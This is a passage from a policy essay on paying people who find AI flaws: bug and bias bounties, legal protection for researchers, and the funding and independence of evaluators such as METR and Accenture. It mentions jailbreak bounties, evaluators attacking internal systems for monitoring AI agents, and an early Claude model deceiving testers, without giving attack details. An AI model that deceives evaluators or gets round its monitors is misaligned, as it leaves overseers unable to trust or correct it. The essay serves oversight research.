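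Companies can also underrate a flaw that their models share. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak is less serious if attackers can get the same help from another company's model. That is reasonable when deciding whether to withdraw one model, but if five developers apply the same test to a shared flaw, each will give it a low rating because the other four have it too. A fund that all five paid into could set one reward for the flaw, pay it once, and pass the details to everyone affected.

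### Bounties for bias

In 2021, Twitter held what was probably the first bounty contest for algorithmic bias. It published the code that chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview, and invited people to show how the code could cause harm. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, received $3,500 for showing that it favoured faces that were slim, young and light-skinned. Other winners showed that it disadvantaged older people and favoured Latin script over Arabic.

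The contest worked partly because it had a narrow target. Entrants could run the program as often as they liked, and the judges scored each entry by the type of harm, its severity and the number of people affected. Twitter had also largely stopped using the program by then, so the findings did the company little damage. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he dismissed most of the team that had organised the contest, and the company did not hold the contest again.

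*Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), by Josh Kenway, Camille François, Deborah Raji and colleagues, examined how far the bug bounty model could spread. They saw promise in it, but warned that bounties bring problems from the security industry, including insecure work for bounty hunters and limits on what can be tested that suit the company. People harmed by a biased system may lack the skills or access to test it. For example, a woman rejected by a hiring program sees only the decision about her, but needs hundreds of others to show a pattern.

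Other contests have followed, mostly small and outside the leading developers' regular bounties. In early 2024 the US Department of Defense offered $24,000 in bounties for examples of bias in chatbots. A more ambitious contest was held at the DEF CON hacking conference that August, when 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024), by Sean McGregor and colleagues, describes how participants earned money by showing that the model's documentation needed to change. For example, a participant could challenge a claim in the documentation that the model refused harmful requests by collecting evidence that it often complied with one type.

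This approach deals with several of the pricing problems. A single bad answer proves little, so hunters had to submit a set of tests that showed a pattern. A report could be valid even if nobody knew how to retrain the model, because the developer could at least correct its description of the model. But the rewards depend on how much the developer has promised, so a report of bias could not prove a company wrong if it had claimed nothing about bias.

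### Legal protection or larger rewards

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who find flaws in AI systems lack the protections and reporting channels that software researchers have. Developers' terms of service often forbid bypassing safeguards, so a researcher who tests a model without permission may lose an account or face a lawsuit. Many do not know whom to tell about a flaw. Some report it to only one company when several are affected, and others post it on social media or say nothing.

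Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules, whether or not the researcher has joined a bounty. They also propose a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that would send each report to every affected developer. Their main concern is who can report safely and who receives the report, and larger rewards for a few invited bounty hunters would not change either.

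A rough calculation supports promises not to sue researchers. Suppose a researcher sees a 2 per cent chance of legal trouble that would cost $500,000, and a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw. The legal risk costs the researcher $10,000 on average, whether or not the search succeeds. Since only one search in ten earns the bounty, the developer would have to raise it by $100,000 to offset that risk. A credible promise not to sue, by contrast, would cost the developer very little.

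The proposed protection covers only people who follow rules, such as reporting promptly and leaving other users' data alone, so criminals could not get it merely by calling themselves researchers. A developer could still act against someone who sold a jailbreak. It is less clear how a developer should treat a stranger's account during testing, because the first hundred prompts from a researcher and from a terrorist may look the same. In an earlier paper, Longpre and colleagues suggested that an independent body could approve researchers in advance.

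Legal protection alone does not compensate researchers for their time. If the search in the example takes 100 hours and the researcher could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, it costs another $10,000, so the reward would again have to be $100,000 for the search to pay. University researchers may do it anyway for a publication, but people without a salary often cannot. OpenAI's 2024 rules offered legal protection for research on model safety but refused, with few exceptions, to pay for it. Protection without payment suits flaws that people find by chance, and curl still received good reports after it stopped paying. It is less likely to produce months of work on a rare and dangerous failure.

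Developers should probably offer protection to everyone first, because it costs little, and reserve large rewards for the failures that take the most effort to find. They should not make protection depend on signing a confidentiality agreement, because a researcher would then have to give up that protection to warn the public.

### What an unclaimed prize is worth

When Anthropic defended Fable 5 against the government in June, it pointed out that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. But a bounty that turns up no flaw is poor evidence that the model has none. The 2025 challenge produced one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If hunters found them in Fable 5 at the same rate, 1,000 hours of searching would still produce none about 76 per cent of the time. The public bounty's result would therefore be likely even if the safeguards were no better than in 2025.

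Anthropic had other evidence, including thousands of hours of testing by governments, private groups and its own staff, and the two sets of safeguards covered different subjects. The safeguards may well be much stronger. But 1,000 hours is about six months of work for one person, and a criminal group or foreign government could put in far more.

The rewards may also be too small to attract a long search. Finding a universal jailbreak would take 3,700 hours at the 2025 rate. At $100 an hour, that is $370,000 worth of work, about ten times Anthropic's top reward and seven times OpenAI's. AI tools may have made the search cheaper since then, but better safeguards have made it harder.

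A developer also chooses the questions, the subject, the model and often the hunters, so it can leave out whatever it would rather not hear about. Within those limits, the bounties have produced real findings at a low price. But they don't pay anyone to assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate or whether it should release a model. In 2025, Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of its deception. Anthropic's current terms would pay nothing for that advice, because they cover only biological jailbreaks.

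## Who pays AI evaluators, and what their reports have shown

A few outside organisations judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, which no bounty pays for. By late 2026, Anthropic was paying the consultancy Accenture, donors were funding METR, and taxpayers were funding institutes in Britain and the United States. Most of these organisations call themselves evaluators. METR has said it never meant to claim that it had audited anything, but it examines a developer's evidence and publishes an opinion on it, which is much of what an auditor does.

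### Accenture, which also sells Claude

Anthropic and Accenture announced their agreement in September 2026, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which Anthropic says will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Embedded evaluators, as Anthropic calls them, have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training and talk directly to staff.

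This is a lot of money for a small field. Anthropic's share is $200 million a year. If employing an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, that would pay for 400 people. Brundage and colleagues thought that only a few hundred people anywhere did such work full-time.

Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million from Anthropic would be only about 0.3 per cent of it. But the Faculty staff who work at Anthropic may depend on the contract far more than Accenture does, just as the Arthur Andersen partners in charge of Enron's audit depended on Enron more than their firm did.

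Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's model Claude. In December 2025 the two companies set up a business group built around Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. A consultancy that recommends Claude to its clients has a reason to play down faults that a customer who only used the model would want to know about.

Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets these conditions, but the team doing the work might not. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Outsiders therefore have little idea what would happen if Accenture's team found something that Anthropic wanted to keep quiet.

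### METR, which takes no fee

METR is funded mostly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

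A developer therefore cannot threaten to cut METR's fee, but it can still refuse access. METR could use its donations to buy tokens, but it would need the developer's permission to see internal records.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices since October, using company equipment. METR publishes the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

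In its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether an important finding depended on the redacted material. These terms are better than some METR has accepted before. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its text.

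Some of METR's work produces findings that a developer can check for itself. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October an employee of METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Developers have good reason to welcome such findings, because they can fix the weaknesses before anyone exploits them. An opinion on whether a developer has understated its risks is less welcome, so giving one is a harder test of an evaluator's independence.

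### A conclusion without enough evidence

In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Its argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to do all of it.

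METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. An auditor anxious to please could have published the agreement and left out the criticism without saying anything false.

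METR also published its review of the report as Anthropic had first written it, although it expected Anthropic to revise the report. It published a second review covering the likely changes, but recommended the original. Without the original, readers might have seen a corrected report and a mild review and never learned what had been wrong.

Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR's review did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

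METR (2026) was less critical in March, when it reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work and thought the evidence was generally clear. The difference between the two reviews is mildly reassuring, because readers learn little from an auditor that always reaches the same verdict.

### Two versions of one estimate

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have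 told readers more than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR found the difference between the public and private versions of the report because Anthropic had shown it the private text. No outsider could have found that difference by testing a released model.

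METR also made its own estimate, with access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main analysis of published benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

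The team settled on two partly because of evidence that readers cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

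Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR had been more comfortable with redactions a year earlier, when it found them justified on balance in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic was the company under examination, and it decided what to withhold. Its reason may be good, since a recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to competitors and possibly dangerous to publish. A regulator could read the full text in confidence and rule on disputed redactions, or a second team could repeat the analysis, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Accenture's evaluators may eventually have enough access to repeat it, but Anthropic pays them.

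### Friends, tokens and a revocable pass

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. He named METR as an example and cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks as a precedent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answered that it is not.

The most serious objection is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. A bank supervisor, by contrast, works for the government and can invoke the law.

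METR's refusal of company money does not answer this objection. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers on a flat fee still favoured their own side. People who share a social circle with a developer's staff could judge the developer kindly even without being paid. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. Readers can then discount a report, but they can't know by how much. Gyges suggests that METR should pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would be cheap and would at least give readers an outside account of those conflicts in place of METR's own.

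Gyges also makes two arguments about money. The first is that accepting free tokens worth millions of dollars is a form of payment. This is fair, though METR's recent fundraising suggests it could survive without them. The second concerns the source of a grant to METR. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone knew where the money would end up but admits having no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, METR has several other large donors, so this argument seems weaker than the one about friendships.

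The objection about staff numbers is harder to dismiss. METR had about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people in an office can follow only a few decisions closely. Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic, could supply far more people but has a much larger financial conflict of interest.

Finally, Gyges points out that METR works at Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic allows it. The best evidence that this kind of dependence affects reports comes from METR itself. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with several companies, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with them and that this had influenced the pilot's design and METR's later judgement calls. It gave companies a "silent exit option", apparently a way to leave without publicity. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting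 redactions, and in some cases chose not to make an unflattering claim.

A non-profit with no fee to lose still softened some of what it published. It told its readers it had done so, which few of the garages or rating agencies in older markets ever did.

### What critical reports can establish

METR has behaved better than Gyges's argument suggests. It criticised Anthropic in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in October. Apollo also worked for Anthropic again after warning about Claude Opus 4. These cases are enough to reject the claim that an auditor can never criticise a developer it depends on.

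Published reports do not show how often auditors stay silent. Suppose auditors find serious problems in 20 engagements but omit or soften them in five. Readers see 15 critical reports, just as they would if auditors had found problems in only 15 engagements and reported them all. To tell the difference, readers would need a list of every engagement, including those that ended early. If auditors can quit without disclosing it, that list will lack its most informative entries.

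METR may also face a harder test of its independence in the future. In both the May and the November reviews, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, and disagreed about the evidence or the warning threshold. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when the May review appeared, so no launch depended on that review. METR would need more independence to say that a finished model was too dangerous to release, when the delay might cost the developer $50 million.

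METR might also miss deliberate deception by a developer. Its 2025 review relied on documents and answers from the company it was reviewing, and METR said the review's practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game them. An honest auditor can repeat a developer's lie without knowing it, whether donations or fees fund its work.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are talking about "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it. Developers seldom make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Unlike financial auditors, who can compare a company's accounts with written rules, AI auditors often have to decide what the rules should be, which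 makes a biased opinion harder to distinguish from a reasonable one.

### Public money and other donors

Government institutes do not need a developer's fees or a donor's approval, but public funding does not guarantee them access to unreleased models. The UK's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year. It can test any model on public sale, but it has depended on developers' cooperation to test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not given it this early access, despite having promised it at the UK's AI summit the previous November. Access has improved since then.

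A government can also have a stake in the result. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The commerce secretary presented this as proof of American dominance. The tests may have been fair, but the department is responsible for promoting American industry and would have found the opposite result awkward to publish.

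Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits of frontier AI and develop standards for them. AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself. By its launch in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million from donors including Coefficient Giving, a company that insures AI products, and some non-executive employees of AI developers. METR would have had to refuse the employees' donations. Brundage defended accepting them by saying that people inside the companies know where the problems are and want more accountability. That is plausible, but many of these employees also own shares whose value depends on what auditors report.

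The table compares the main arrangements.

| Organisation | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with investment by Accenture | Anthropic, by not renewing the agreement | No standards yet |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, with free tokens from developers | Anthropic, by withdrawing access | METR, after redactions by Anthropic |
| Apollo | Developers that hire it, and donors | The developer, by not hiring it again | Often the developer, in documents released with a model |
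| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government, or a developer that withholds unreleased models | The institute, within its agreements with developers |
| AVERI | Donors | Its donors | AVERI, which does not audit developers |

Each row has a different payer, but in every row that involves examining unreleased models, the developer can stop the work. A pooled fund like the one Anthropic says it would prefer would change who pays, but the developer could still stop the work unless it were also required to give access to whichever auditor the fund sent.

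### A benchmark with a hidden sponsor

Conflicts of interest do the most damage when readers learn about them late. In November 2024 the non-profit Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them; earlier models had solved under 2 per cent. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

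OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said a contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of o3's launch, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping back a separate set to check the results.

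Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent. That version differed from the announced one and probably used less computing power. The set of problems had also changed, so the gap between the announced score and Epoch's result is not evidence of cheating. But because of the secrecy, readers could not rule out misuse. A one-sentence disclosure of OpenAI's sponsorship in November would have let them take it into account when judging the December score.

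Epoch AI now publishes donations of $70,000 or more. Its *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Gyges's complaint about grants from investors in Anthropic would therefore apply more directly to Epoch than to METR. This matters because METR's main benchmark analysis of Anthropic used a version of an index that Epoch designed.

### Audits that employers did not post

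Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants to have the tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. Auditors can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers, about 5 per cent. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool because a person makes the final decision, or might be breaking the law. The students could not tell which.

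Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit but, on their lawyers' advice, had not posted it. An employer that posts nothing risks a fine of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, while one that posts evidence of bias risks a discrimination lawsuit. A better way of paying auditors would not have helped in those cases, because the public would not have seen even an honest audit.

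New York City did little to check whether companies were hiding anything. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

A law on frontier AI could avoid some of this by requiring every covered developer to file a statement each year, whether or not it had commissioned an audit. A missing statement would then be a clear violation. The auditor could also send its report directly to the regulator, which would prevent the developer from withholding it.

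### Pledges, licences and legal shields

Governments have so far mostly encouraged audits of frontier AI instead of requiring them. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The state's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

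In September 2026 Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge does not settle what "independent" means. METR would qualify under one standard and Accenture would not. Under another, Accenture would qualify because it gets so little of its revenue from Anthropic, while METR's friendships would disqualify it. Unless someone else sets the standard, each developer can choose a definition that its preferred auditor meets.

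A more ambitious idea is for governments to license private bodies to certify developers. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and private regulators would compete to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government could revoke the licence of any that missed the targets.

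Recent bills call such bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed an early form of the scheme, in which certification would be voluntary but would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage that their models caused.

Supporters argue that legislators cannot keep detailed safety rules up to date, and that governments struggle to hire people who could earn far more in industry. Private verifiers could change their tests within weeks. The legal defence would give developers a reason to join. Verifiers would risk losing their licences, much as auditors in DeAngelo's theory risk losing future earnings.

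Critics reply that the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, and the legal defence could make this conflict of interest worse. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages and a certificate would halve that. The certificate is worth $25 million a year to the developer, however carefully the verifier looked, so a lenient verifier has something valuable to sell. The defence would also make it harder for victims to sue, and lawsuits are one way bad safety work comes to light. Weil's alternative, mandatory insurance, would at least leave the insurer paying for some of its own mistakes.

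The threat of losing a licence is only as strong as the government's ability to spot a bad verifier, which *Both eyes open* assumed. Officials who lack the expertise to examine developers may also lack the expertise to examine verifiers. A body like the one that inspects American financial auditors could help, if it had its own technical staff and could demand a verifier's unredacted files.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels run from audits of limited length and scope to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. These labels would make it harder for a developer to pass off a short test through an ordinary user account as a full examination, though they would not make an auditor honest. METR's assessments of Anthropic would fall well short of the top level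 despite METR's unusual access, because Anthropic could refuse requests and METR relied on what Anthropic gave it.

Employees can sometimes report what an auditor never sees, but lawmakers have been slower to offer them rewards than protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would let employees who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement, twice their lost pay and compensation for other damage. It would not give them a share of any penalty. An engineer who expected to lose $2 million in future earnings by reporting a developer could recover some of that loss by winning a case, but would receive no reward for taking the risk.
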